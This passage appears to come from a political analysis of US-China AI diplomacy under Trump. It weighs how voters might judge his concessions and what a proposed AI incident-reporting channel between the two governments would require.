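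The talks are a weak test mainly because Trump gave up so little. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, respondents could punish a president for withdrawing troops. Trump's government tightened chip controls three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, and he came back with a pledge that doesn't restrict any company. A dovish president might have lost little support over the same terms. The nearest comparison is Biden's nuclear pledge, but he made it after his party had lost the 2024 election, when he could no longer lose votes over it.

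The incident channel could provide a better test if the governments make it work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested cases such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Companies would want the sensitive information in their reports protected, and Triolo thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well governments protected that information.

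Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the US and China would allow. But even this modest channel would probably require Trump to accept compulsory reporting by American companies, after a year in which he kept every safety measure voluntary. His supporters would then be judging a requirement that came partly from an agreement with Beijing.
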